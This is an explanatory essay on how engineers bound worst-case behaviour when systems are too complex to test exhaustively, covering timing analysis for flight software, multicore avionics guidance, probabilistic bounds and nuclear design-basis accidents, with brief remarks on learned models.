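# Bounding the worst case instead of checking every case: how engineers assure systems too complex to enumerate, and where the method fails for learned models

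## Why every case cannot be checked, and what a worst-case bound is

Worst-case bounding is a way of assuring a system that has too many possible behaviours to check one by one. Engineers choose a quantity that matters, such as a temperature, a delay or a failure rate, and prove or estimate a limit that it will not exceed. If the limit is tolerable, they accept the system, even though they have not examined most of its possible behaviours. Engineers use this method for flight software and nuclear reactors, and researchers are trying to apply it to learned models, which are programs, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

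Engineers need such a method because, as Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, a system may meet endlessly many circumstances and go wrong in endlessly many ways, while the people who check it have finite time and money. They can give good reasons to believe it will do no harm, but they cannot give an absolute guarantee.

### The arithmetic of enumeration

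Even a small program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^19, because each number can have 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) values. A machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to test every pair. A third 32-bit input would multiply that time by another 4.3 billion, to roughly 2.5 trillion years. A machine a thousand times faster would finish the two-input job in about seven months but would still need about 2.5 billion years for three inputs.

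Learned models often take far larger inputs. Even a small grey image, 28 by 28 pixels with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10^1888 possible versions. If a program has memory, its output also depends on earlier inputs, so the tester would have to check sequences of inputs as well as single ones.

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) recalled that before digital computers, some digital systems had few enough states for engineers to test them exhaustively. Parnas submitted this set of essays on resigning from a panel that advised the American missile-defence programme. Computer hardware has vastly more states, but manufacturers assemble it from many copies of small circuits, so they can test one circuit completely and rely on the repetition. Software has no such repetition. Programmers can divide a program into small modules and analyse each in full, which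 Parnas thought clearly helps, but the surprises then come from conditions that arise when the modules interact, and there are too many of these for a human mind to hold.

### Where unpredictability comes from

Counting inputs makes sense only if the same input always gives the same result. Engineers call a system non-deterministic when they cannot predict its behaviour from the inputs they can observe and control. This can happen in three quite different ways.

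The system may make random choices. A language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, usually draws each piece at random from a list of likely ones. The system may also have internal state that its engineers do not see, very often related to timing. The same program with the same data can run faster or slower depending on what earlier work left in the processor's fast memory, and several computers working together can carry out their steps in a different order from one run to the next. Parnas mentioned a space shuttle flight that failed to start, despite extensive testing, because the wrong combination of sequences occurred. Finally, the system's surroundings may be unpredictable. If nobody can foresee the order of outside events, the order of the program's responses is also unpredictable, however orderly the program is.

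A neural network need not have any of these problems. It passes its input through layers of multiplication, addition and a simple non-linear step, using multipliers, called weights, that are set by training. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the network is mathematically a deterministic function, so the same input gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Its engineers still cannot tell what it will do on an untried input without running it, because its millions or billions of weights don't provide a shorter description of its behaviour. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, observed more generally that the inner workings of today's complex models are not transparent to their users. An opaque function is nearly as hard to assure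 as a random one, but the engineers have the complete function as a list of numbers, so a proof about it is possible in principle.

### Observed maximum, true worst case, sound bound

Three values, always in the same order, underlie any worst-case argument:

observed maximum ≤ true worst case ≤ sound bound

The observed maximum is the worst value found in testing. The true worst case is the worst value the system can reach under its intended conditions, and it is usually unknown. A sound bound is a limit that the true worst case cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. *The worst-case execution-time problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) puts these three values in this order for the running times of programs. The exact worst-case running time cannot be computed in general, because a method that could compute it for any program would also solve the halting problem, which is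 known to be unsolvable (*WCET Basics*, Hamburg University of Technology).

A toy example shows the largest tested value, the true worst case and a bound together. Suppose a controller takes a sensor reading x between 0 and 1 and commands a force of x(1 − x) newtons. A tester who tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 sees a largest force of 0.24 newtons. The true worst case is 0.25 newtons, at x = 0.5, which the tester skipped. An analyst who doesn't know this can reason that x and 1 − x are each at most 1, so the force is at most 1 newton. That bound is sound but very loose. Looseness, which engineers also call pessimism, is the gap between a sound bound and the true worst case, here 0.75 newtons.

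The analyst can lower the bound by cutting the range into smaller pieces and repeating the reasoning on each. Halves give a bound of 0.5, quarters give 0.375 and tenths give 0.30. Testing approaches the true worst case from below and proof approaches it from above, but lack of time can stop either one before it gets there.

An unfinished proof can lead engineers to reject a good system, whereas unfinished testing can lead them to accept a bad one. This is because the analyst's bound is above the true maximum force, while the tester's highest measurement is below it. If the force must not exceed 0.4 newtons, the controller is acceptable, but an analyst who stopped at halves would reject it. If the limit is 0.245 newtons, all the tester's measurements are within it, but the controller can exceed it.

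### The parts of a bounding argument

The example contains everything a bounding argument needs. The quantity bounded is the force. The operating domain, meaning the inputs and conditions for which the engineers claim the bound, is the range of readings from 0 to 1. The model of the system is the formula x(1 − x), which stands in for the real sensor, code and motor. The bound is 0.375 after the range is cut into quarters. The acceptance limit, which the engineers fix in advance and the bound must not exceed, is 0.4.

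Any of these can be wrong while the mathematics is right. If the sensor breaks and reports a reading of 3, the formula gives −6 newtons, fifteen times the acceptance limit and in the opposite direction. The proof was valid, but it did not cover that reading. The model can also leave out something the real machine does. Parnas (2011) warned in *Keeping Things "As Simple As Possible, but Not Simpler"* that verifying a model establishes properties only of the model. Or the engineers may have bounded the wrong quantity, if it turns out that the arm's speed injures people, not its force.

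Sometimes nobody can define an operating domain, which was one of Parnas's reasons for distrusting the missile-defence software. For a system with strict deadlines, programmers often build in a schedule for the heaviest expected load. In a missile attack, the enemy would determine both the load and which sensors and computers survived to handle it. Parnas wrote that "we cannot even predict the 'worst case' with any confidence".

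The acceptance limit differs from the other parts because it is a decision about how much risk to take. Rushby (2017) explains in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that American aviation rules require a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which the regulator's guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of even one such failure. They did not find the requirement unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

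### Why one heavy load can test a bridge but not a program

Engineers in older fields do not check every case either. To test a bridge, they can park heavy lorries on it and measure how far it bends. If the bending under 100 tonnes is tolerable, they do not go on to test lighter loads.

Two properties of the bridge justify this. Its response is continuous, so a small change in load makes only a small change in bending, and the bridge won't behave unexpectedly between two tested loads. The response also grows with the load, so the heaviest load is the worst one. Both properties hold for a stationary load within the normal operating range. Wind and marching feet need separate analysis. Parnas attributed the reliability of traditional engineering to continuity, because a system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises". A National Academies report on dependable software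 also noted that continuity lets engineers draw broad conclusions about a physical object from a few sample points, which they can rarely do with software.

A program can work correctly on four billion values and fail on the next because of a single comparison in its code. It also has no equivalent of the heaviest lorry a bridge must carry. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. Testing a program with large volumes of data shows how it handles large volumes, but the combination that makes it fail may occur under a light load. They also argued that equally complex hardware performing the same function may be just as hard to validate, because the difficulty comes from design faults.

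How much assurance testing can give about software has long been disputed. Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990), in *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, counted methods for testing software "among the most controversial issues facing this age of high technology". Some programs do resemble the bridge. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) worked on programs that compute continuous functions that only rise or only fall. They first analysed the code to establish that the function has this shape, and then a defined set of tests was enough for a result that covers more than the tested values. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM* on research into proving programs continuous, suggested that testers manage with limited testing by assuming that the gaps between their tests carry little risk.

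Continuity lets tests prove a bound only when we know a limit on how fast the output can change. In the toy example, the force never changes by more than 1 newton per unit of x. The six tests were 0.2 apart, so every reading lies within 0.1 of a tested one. The largest force in the tests was 0.24 newtons, so no force can exceed 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.34 newtons. This bound is tighter than the one from the cut into quarters. With ten inputs, though, the same grid needs 6^10 tests, about 60 million.

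Neural networks have something in common with both the bridge and the program. Like the bridge, most of them respond continuously to changes in input. But their output can change so steeply that an input change too small for a person to notice reverses the result, as can happen in a program. There is also generally no equivalent of load, a single quantity that makes their behaviour steadily worse as it increases.

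### What a run of passed tests rules out

Where a sound bound is unobtainable, tests can still support a statistical bound: a limit on a failure rate that holds with a stated confidence, for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets. The chance that it passes one randomly drawn test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Once n is large enough that

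(1 − p)^n ≤ α

a clean run would be a rare event, with a probability of at most α, for any system whose failure rate is p or more. Engineers then rule out such a rate with confidence 1 − α. For p = 1% and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the smallest sufficient n is 299, since 0.99^299 is about 0.0495. A single failure among the 299 spoils the claim. A tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs 473 tests for the same result.

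The 95% describes the test procedure. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests at most one time in twenty. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system is good enough, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before testing.

The same arithmetic works for a measured quantity. With 95% confidence, no more than 1% of cases exceed the largest of 299 independent measurements. We still don't know how far those cases exceed it, or how severe the failures in the remaining 1% are. A sound bound differs mainly in that it covers every case in the operating domain.

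The formula's conditions are hard to meet. Testers must draw the cases independently, from the same mix that the system will meet in use, and must recognise failures when they occur. Parnas called the match with actual use very difficult to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody had a way to convert it into a figure for another environment. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, found that even the annex on this subject in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, was not a helpful guide. The number of tests needed also becomes impractically large for very low failure rates.

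Confidence that a design is free of faults can reduce the amount of testing needed. Rushby wrote the probability that a system fails on a given demand as the probability that it contains a fault, multiplied by the probability that a faulty system fails on that demand. Early assessors of nuclear protection systems seem to have assumed that a fault was present, so they needed tests to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. If they had accepted a 90% probability that the design had no faults, a tested rate below one in 100 would have given the same overall figure. At 95% confidence, this would have reduced the number of failure-free tests required from 2,995 to 299. Rushby cautioned that this was a simplification, because a full treatment has to justify separating the two probabilities.

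### Tolerable at worst and correct on every input

A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of acceptable behaviour, on every input. *Technical Perspective* describes such a proof as usually all or nothing, since leaving out any inputs makes it incomplete. A worst-case bound claims less and needs a specification only of the quantity that must stay within the limit.

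A worst-case bound does not show that the system does its job. A controller that always commands zero force stays within the limit of 0.4 newtons but is useless, and one that pushes when it should pull may also stay within it. Engineers who rely on a bound to accept a system also accept every error within that bound, including errors they have never seen, so they need separate evidence that the system is useful.

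Learned models often have no full specification to verify them against. For example, nobody has defined in terms of pixels what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian. *Science of Safe AI* noted that formal verification, besides scaling badly, often cannot handle properties that concern meaning, because these typically have no analytical form. A worst-case bound avoids this problem only if someone can express the harm itself as a quantity, which is much harder for the effects of a piece of text than for a force or a temperature.

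Software that meets its requirements can still be unsafe. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements that the software carried out. A bound on the behaviour of the whole aircraft could in principle expose such an error, if it were derived from a model of the aircraft and its surroundings as well as the code.

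## Flight software: bounding how long a program can take

Many times a second, an airliner's flight-control computer reads the sensors and the pilot's controls, calculates how far each control surface should move, and sends the commands. A late command can be as dangerous as an incorrect one, because the surfaces hold their old positions while the aircraft keeps moving, and a command that was right a moment ago may no longer be.

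The deadline for flight control is 10 to 20 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 100 for the aircraft's doors, according to *Assurance of Multicore Processors in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Jean and colleagues, 2017), a report written at the electronics company Thales for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The report notes that a single missed deadline can count as a failure that may be catastrophic.

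The worst-case execution time is the longest time a program can take on a given processor. Many engineers also use the name for their estimates of this time, which Wilhelm's *Determining Bounds on Execution Times* calls a misnomer that causes a lot of confusion. A flight computer runs many programs, called tasks. Engineers find an upper bound on the worst-case execution time of each task, then check that every task meets its deadline even if all of them take as long as their bounds allow. A task may overrun in flight if its bound is too low, and the manufacturer pays for a faster processor than the aircraft needs if the bound is far too high.

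### Why running time depends on what ran before

On older processors, each instruction took a fixed number of clock cycles, which the manual listed. To find the bound, the analyst added up the cycles for instructions that ran in sequence and, wherever the program branched, counted only the slower branch.

Processor designers have since added features that make programs faster on average but their timing much harder to predict. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data and instructions. A request is a hit if the cache holds what is needed and a miss if it has to come from main memory. A pipeline lets the processor start one instruction before it has finished the previous ones. With branch prediction, the processor predicts which way a branch will go and fetches the instructions on that path in advance.

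As a result, the same instruction can take very different times in different runs. Wilhelm followed a multiply instruction through a PowerPC processor and found that it took 4 cycles at best and 41 at worst. Fetching the instruction takes 1 cycle from the cache but about 30 from main memory. The multiplication takes 1 cycle for small numbers and 3 for larger ones, and the result may wait up to 6 cycles in a queue. The instruction may also wait up to 19 cycles for an earlier one to finish using the arithmetic unit. That wait cannot follow a 30-cycle fetch, though, because the earlier instruction will have finished by then. Adding up every possible delay would therefore overestimate the worst case.

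Which of these delays occur depends on the contents of the cache and the pipeline, and so on everything the processor has done recently.

### From machine code to a bound

Static analysis derives a bound from the program's code without running it. To make this possible, programmers of real-time software write only programs that are certain to stop. They limit the number of iterations in every loop, and they either forbid functions that call themselves or limit how deeply the calls can nest.

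The analysis tool starts from the machine code, because a compiler rearranges the source code too much for it to be a guide to timing. The tool divides the machine code into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor can enter only at the top and leave only at the bottom. It then builds a control-flow graph, which shows which blocks can follow which. The graph contains every path the program can take and usually some it cannot, such as one that requires the same reading to be both above and below a threshold.

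The tool next works out the maximum number of times each loop can run, using the range of values that each variable can hold. If a counter starts at 0, rises by 1 each time and ends the loop at 10, the loop runs at most 10 times. No method can find such limits for every program, so engineers sometimes have to supply them.

The hardest step is to bound how long each block can take, given all the states the processor might be in when it reaches the block. Tools do this by abstract interpretation, which replaces the many possible states with one compact description that covers them all. The description may include states that can never occur, which loosens the bound, but it must include every state that can occur, because otherwise the block could take longer than the bound. Researchers bound the outputs of neural networks in a similar way, using intervals of values in place of cache contents.

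For the cache, the tool keeps two lists at each point in the program: the memory blocks that must be in the cache and those that may be. Suppose one side of a branch leaves blocks A and B in the cache, and the other leaves B and C. After the two sides rejoin, B must be there, while A and C may be. A request for B will hit, a request for another block D will miss, and a request for A could do either, so the tool has to allow for both. Tools are also more precise when they analyze the first round of a loop separately, since it often loads the cache for the later rounds.

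Nobody has found an equally compact description for pipelines, so tools track large sets of individual pipeline states. The states can number in the millions for one average-sized block on a PowerPC 7448.

The tool now has a time bound for every block and a limit on every loop, and it needs the longest path through the graph. It finds the path by integer linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum of whole-number quantities under constraints. Suppose a loop runs at most 10 times. Each round has 4 cycles of overhead and then takes either a fast branch of 8 cycles or a slow branch of 20. If n is the number of rounds, f the number of times the fast branch runs and s the number of times the slow one runs, the tool has to

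maximise 4n + 8f + 20s, subject to f + s = n and n ≤ 10.

The largest total comes from taking the slow branch every time, which gives 10 × (4 + 20) = 240 cycles. If the tool can prove that the slow branch runs at most twice, it adds the constraint s ≤ 2, and the bound falls to 40 + 8 × 8 + 2 × 20 = 144 cycles. The tool can then show that the same program fits within a 200-cycle limit.

If an engineer had set the limit of two by mistake and the slow branch could run five times, the loop could take 180 cycles and the bound of 144 would be false. Graydon and Bate (2013), in *Realistic Safety Cases for the Timing of Systems*, argued that developers must justify every such input and show that the tool's model of the processor is correct. That model is often hard to get right because the people who build it have to piece it together from manuals, questions to the processor's designers and experiments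 on the chip.

### When a faster step makes the whole run slower

When the tool cannot tell whether a request will hit or miss the cache, on many powerful processors it must consider both possibilities. Assuming a miss would save a great deal of work, but it is unsound on these processors because of timing anomalies, in which a cache hit can make the whole program take longer than a miss would.

Wilhelm defined them by comparing two assumptions about the processor's state, such as a hit and a miss. Switching from one assumption to the other changes the time of a single instruction by ΔT_local and the time of the whole program by ΔT. The most troublesome case is

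ΔT_local < 0 and ΔT > 0,

where the instruction finishes sooner and the program finishes later. The definition also covers a local delay that lengthens the whole run by more than the delay itself.

Researchers observed this case on the Motorola ColdFire 5307. When a piece of data was in the cache, the processor immediately fetched instructions from the predicted side of a branch. When the prediction was wrong, these useless instructions could push two blocks of data that the program needed later out of the cache. The cache hit then saved one slow access to main memory but caused two. After a miss, the processor could detect the wrong prediction before making the harmful fetch.

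On a processor like this, the worst case for each part need not add up to the worst case for the whole, so engineers cannot test it as they would test a bridge, with its heaviest load. They also cannot safely calculate the time with no cache misses and then add a fixed penalty for each possible miss, because one event can cause a larger delay elsewhere. The tool therefore has to follow every possibility it cannot rule out and analyse the cache and pipeline together. Wilhelm and colleagues pointed out that engineers who rely on measurement have a related problem, because they cannot safely pick one starting state as the worst and measure only from there.

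### Industrial use and measured looseness

Static timing analysis moved into industry after 1998, when researchers founded AbsInt in Saarbrücken to sell a tool called aiT. Airbus was among the first companies to see the tool's potential, and a European research project helped adapt it to avionics. NASA used aiT in 2010 while investigating reports that Toyota cars had accelerated unintentionally.

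Engineers estimate how loose these bounds are by comparing them with the longest observed running time. This gap is at least as large as the true overestimate, because the longest observed run may be shorter than the true worst case. In early results for the PowerPC 755, the bound for a task was typically about 25% above the measured time, and the analysis took 12 hours per program on average. AbsInt's developers reported overestimates below 10% for simpler processors.

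Graydon and Bate gave a less favourable account. They reported that engineers consider a bound within 20% of the observed maximum very good, and that the overestimate can exceed 100% on processors with several levels of cache. For some processors, no static tool existed. Most developers used the observed maximum, sometimes with a safety margin. A hybrid method measures each block separately and combines the results along the longest path. This seems less likely to underestimate the worst case, but nobody knows how much less.

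DO-178B, the aviation software standard at the time, called for developers to determine worst-case timing. Its official clarification accepted testing as a way to find the worst-case execution time (WCET) only "if it can be demonstrated that the test provides WCET". Graydon and Bate found no guidance on how to demonstrate this. Their conversations with practitioners led them to think that measurement might be the more common method, even in aviation.

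Developers also prepare for overruns. A computer can repeat its last command if a new one is late, or a separate timer can reset the processor. The right response depends on how good the bound is. If the analysis leaves hardware failure as the only likely cause of an overrun, a reset makes sense. If the bound is only the longest time seen in a small set of tests, even a healthy computer can be expected to overrun occasionally, and a reset could make matters worse.

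### Several programs on one chip

Each core of a multicore processor can run its own program, but the cores share main memory, the connections to it and often a cache. When two cores try to use the same resource at once, one has to wait, which engineers call interference. The chip's manufacturer sees the wait as a performance bottleneck, but an avionics company considers it a fault because it makes a program's timing depend on unrelated programs running on other cores.

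Mutuel and colleagues ran a test program on one core of a four-core P5040 processor while the other cores made heavy demands on memory. Simple memory reads took up to three times as long as they did alone, and a program that combines cockpit data took almost four times as long. They also cited an experiment on the eight-core P4080 that found a slowdown by a factor of 20. These are the largest slowdowns observed, so the true worst case could be greater.

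Engineers can get a sound bound by assuming that every memory request waits as long as possible. Maiza, Rihani and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Timing Verification Techniques for Multi-Core Real-Time Systems*, warned that on m cores this bound can be m or more times the bound for the program running alone. The guaranteed performance of the whole chip is then no better than that of a single core. If engineers instead analyse every way the programs' requests can interleave, there are soon too many states to handle.

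Mutuel and colleagues proposed a procedure for avionics companies. Engineers list the paths through which one core could delay another, and call a path an interference channel if they observe a delay on it. They then give each channel one of four tags, and the tag determines what they do next.

| Tag | Finding | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The delay has a bound, and the equipment can tolerate it | None needed |
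| Unacceptable | The delay has a bound, but it is too large | Mitigate |
| Unbounded | The engineers could not establish a bound | Mitigate |
| Faulty | The tests triggered a failure inside the processor | Investigate with the manufacturer, then mitigate if necessary |

Engineers can mitigate interference inside the processor by restricting its use, for example by allowing no more than two cores to request main memory at the same time. They then have to repeat the analysis for every channel that the restriction affects. Outside the processor, they can monitor the programs and take corrective action when one misses its deadline.

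Engineers have traditionally treated a component-by-component analysis as exhaustive. Mutuel and colleagues concluded that multicore processors are too complex for that unless engineers first restrict the scope of the analysis. They recommended starting with which programs the aircraft needs to run, on which cores, and which parts of the chip those programs will use. These choices define what they called the usage domain, which is the operating domain for a timing bound. Engineers can leave any path that is unreachable within this domain out of the analysis.

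Restricting the scope makes the analysis smaller but does not guarantee that it is complete. Manufacturers keep parts of their designs secret, and the number of test scenarios grows exponentially. Mutuel and colleagues thought that probably no single method would be exhaustive for such chips, and recommended combining tests with partly formal analysis and information from the manufacturer. A company also needs to justify when it stops testing.

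### Enforcing the assumption behind a bound

An engineer who cannot predict what the other cores will do can still limit it. Nowotsch, Paulitsch and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-core Interference-Sensitive WCET Analysis Leveraging Runtime Resource Capacity Enforcement*, gave each program a maximum number of memory accesses. If a program reaches its limit, the operating system suspends it. The time bounds for the other programs therefore hold even if a fault makes that program request memory endlessly.

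They illustrated the calculation with four programs that may make 80, 110, 170 and 250 accesses. The program with 250 can compete with all three others on at most 80 accesses, because the smallest program then has none left. It can compete with two others on the next 30 and with one on the next 60, and it makes the last 80 alone. Suppose that each competing program adds 10 cycles to an access. The total delay is at most

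80 × 30 + 30 × 20 + 60 × 10 + 80 × 0 = 3,600 cycles.

Assuming the worst delay on all 250 accesses would have given 7,500. Nowotsch and colleagues reduced the multicore bound by up to 75% for benchmark programs running on a P4080.

The method works only if engineers can analyse each core separately and then add the delays from sharing. Timing anomalies can make that addition unsound, so engineers must first prove that it is sound for the processor as configured. Nowotsch and colleagues also had to treat the P4080's internal network as a black box, because the manufacturer had not published enough detail about it.

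### What regulators now expect

European and American regulators have since published almost identical guidance in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), from the FAA. Neither document is compulsory, and a company may propose another way to meet the underlying rules. Both cover processors with at least two active cores where some of the software or hardware is at assurance level A, B or C, the three levels that require the most rigorous development.

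At levels A and B, a company must identify the interference channels and verify its means of mitigating them. It must also show that the programs' combined demands never exceed the chip's resources, and that every program has enough time to finish when all the software is running. The FAA says the resource requirement implicitly involves worst-case scenarios. Engineers must treat any channel they discover late in the project like the others.

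A company may analyse each program alone to bound its running time if it has verified that no program can exceed its share of time or resources, whatever the other cores are doing. It may also do this for a single program whose interference it has mitigated. Otherwise, the FAA expects engineers to determine the bound by analysis and confirm it by tests on the real processor, with all the software in its final configuration. The FAA considers simulation less likely than these tests to reveal errors, because interference arises from proprietary mechanisms inside the chip.

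Companies must also detect and contain failures of the processor, possibly with a "safety net" independent of it. Level C software is exempt from this requirement and from the check on total resources. Companies can sometimes skip the interference analysis for Level C software too, but they must then test all the programs together.

The guidance does not cover systems that move programs between cores during operation. It also leaves out simultaneous multithreading, where one physical core runs several streams of instructions at once. The FAA's reason is that neither industry nor regulators have enough experience certifying it. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* (Kaestner, Huembert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed techniques for meeting the new guidance and still described timing verification as very challenging.

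### Estimating a bound from measurements

Some researchers instead accept that a program may very rarely overrun its time limit, and estimate how rarely. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean date the field to 2000 in *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems*. The approach is attractive because engineers can measure a real processor without modeling its interior.

A task that runs every 20 milliseconds runs 180,000 times an hour. If engineers allow it one overrun in a billion hours, the chance of an overrun in any one run must be about 6 × 10^-15. No test campaign can measure a rate that low, so engineers have to extrapolate.

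They do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many measurements. Suppose that the measurements are independent and come from the same distribution. Group them into blocks and keep only the largest value from each. If these maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into a definite pattern as the blocks grow, the theory shows that their distribution must belong to one family:

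G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here G(x) is the probability that a block's maximum is at most x. The location μ describes where the maxima lie, and the scale σ describes how widely they spread. The shape ξ determines how quickly very large values become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)). Engineers fit these three parameters to their measurements, choose a probability they can tolerate, and calculate the time that a block's maximum exceeds with that probability. Researchers have since applied extreme value methods to the outputs of language models.

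In 2012, proponents reported bounds less than 15% above the tightest that any probabilistic method could have given. They needed fewer than 650 runs of each benchmark program.

A small uncertainty in the shape parameter ξ can greatly change the estimate, though. Suppose an engineer makes 1,000 runs, divides them into 20 blocks of 50, and estimates μ at 1,000 cycles and σ at 20. One block in twenty would have a maximum above about 1,059 cycles if ξ = 0, or 1,069 if ξ = 0.1, and 20 maxima are too few to distinguish the two values reliably. But the level that a block's maximum exceeds with a probability of one in a billion is 1,414 cycles if ξ = 0 and 2,389 if ξ = 0.1.

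In its basic form, the theory also requires successive runs to be independent, which they may not be, because one run leaves data in the cache that the next can use. Some versions allow dependence that fades quickly enough, but engineers have to show that it does. Fedotova, Krause and Siemens noted that the method needs an appropriate, complete set of statistical tests to verify that the theory applies. Some researchers have proposed caches that choose at random which data to discard, so that a limited number of runs is more likely to reveal the range of possible times.

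Even independent test runs may not represent how the program runs in operation. Suppose a rare sensor fault sends the program down a slow branch that the tests never reached. The measured times don't include that branch, so the fitted curve can match all of them and still give a bound that is far too low. More tests of the same kind would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong curve. Graydon and Bate complained that analysts typically do not question the validity of the data behind their distributions.

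Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2020) observed in *The Safe and Effective Application of Probabilistic Techniques in Safety-Critical Systems* that industry had been slow to adopt probabilistic methods. They thought the main reason was that these methods did not fit established practice, which is built on worst-case analysis. Regulators, customers and others would have to agree that a statistical model describes how the real system behaves.

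Their alternative was to put the randomness inside the program, where engineers control it. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can need up to 4,950 comparisons to sort 100 items. If the program chooses at random which item to compare the others with, it needs 648 on average, whatever the starting order. Agrawal and colleagues calculated a probability of at most one in 1,000 that it would need more than 966, although their formula omits a term that is negligible only for very long lists. The calculation requires a good random number generator but no assumption about which lists the program will receive. Engineers would still need a worst-case bound on the time each comparison takes.

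## Nuclear reactors: designing for the worst credible accident

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release radioactivity. Pipes, pumps, valves, power lines and people can fail in more combinations than anyone can list. Regulators therefore ask designers to analyse a few very severe accidents. They license the plant if the analysis shows that it stays within set limits in each one.

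A timing tool can cover every path through a program because it has the whole program. Nobody has a comparable description of everything that can happen to a power station, so its safety depends heavily on which accidents the engineers choose to design for.

### From distance to design

The first American safety limit needed no list of accidents. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which at that time both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, set up a committee of outside experts to review reactor safety. The committee, led by the physicist Edward Teller, proposed keeping people away from each reactor by a distance that depended only on its power, as Bartel recounts in *WASH-1400* (2016), a history published by the AEC's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC):

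exclusion distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

One reactor at Hanford, a remote site that made plutonium for weapons, had a power of 250 megawatts, or 250,000 kilowatts. The square root of 250,000 is 500, and dividing by 100 gives a distance of 5 miles. The circles around the Hanford reactors extended beyond the borders of the site. A modern reactor with a heat output of 3,400 megawatts would need more than 18 miles.

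The committee argued that ignorance made such caution necessary, but the government needed the plutonium. The committee then asked General Electric, which ran Hanford, for "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any. In 1953 the company's statistics director at Hanford proposed calculating the probability of a disaster from the probabilities of the small malfunctions and mistakes that would lead to it. Eight months later the company concluded it could not get realistic figures, partly because its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure.

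The AEC relied on engineering judgment instead. Designers drew up a list of "maximum credible accidents", later renamed design-basis accidents, and gave the plant the safety features needed to cope with them. They judged, without calculating probabilities, that a loss of outside power was credible and a meteor strike was not.

In the 1960s, power companies ordered much larger reactors and wanted to build them closer to cities. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission came to rely less on distance and more on safety equipment, with the containment building, a large shell around the reactor, as the last line of defence. In 1967 a task force reported that a melting core could breach the containment of a large reactor if the emergency cooling failed. Engineers could no longer assume that the building would withstand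 any accident inside it, so they had to show that the fuel would not get hot enough to threaten it.

### What a bounding accident covers

The NRC's standard list of design-basis accidents includes a major break in the reactor's cooling circuit, the ejection of a control rod and the stoppage of a main coolant pump. For each class of accident, designers analyse the most severe credible event and make pessimistic assumptions about the rest of the plant.

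In *Supplemental Views*, Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island, explained how pessimistic these assumptions are. Besides the failure that starts the accident, designers must assume that the plant has lost either all its external or all its internal power. They must also assume that one more active component has failed, choosing the one whose failure would make things worst. They cannot count on any active equipment that falls short of the standards for safety-related items.

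If the plant stays within the limits, regulators infer that it can also cope with milder accidents of the same class. Engineers use the same reasoning when they test a bridge with its heaviest load. The inference is valid only if harm grows with the severity of the accident. It also requires a complete list of accident classes, a correctly placed line between credible and incredible events, and limits below the point at which serious damage begins.

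The best-known bounding accident is the large-break loss-of-coolant accident. A main pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes, and emergency pumps have to get water back to the fuel before it overheats. The fuel sits inside zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. Hot cladding reacts with steam, which oxidizes the metal and releases hydrogen. If this makes the tubes brittle before cold water reaches them, they can shatter and may block the flow of water between them.

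The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.46 therefore sets three numerical limits on the calculated results of such an accident:

- The cladding must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) at any point.
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction must not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

### Pessimistic models and 59 computer runs

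Engineers cannot break the main pipe of a working power station to see how hot the fuel gets, so they calculate the temperature with a computer model. Because computing power and research on these accidents were limited when the NRC's predecessor wrote the rules, it set out the features of a deliberately pessimistic model in Appendix K of the regulations.

This pessimism is expensive. *Response Surface Modeling of a Large Break Loss of Coolant Accident* (French, 2010) reports that the peak temperature from an Appendix K model can differ from a realistic estimate by about 45%. The Appendix K result can determine which fuel a plant uses, how long it runs between refuellings and how much power it produces. In 1979, Pigford complained of the NRC's "overwhelming emphasis on conservative models and assumptions" and argued that engineers needed realistic analyses to see how large their safety margins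 were.

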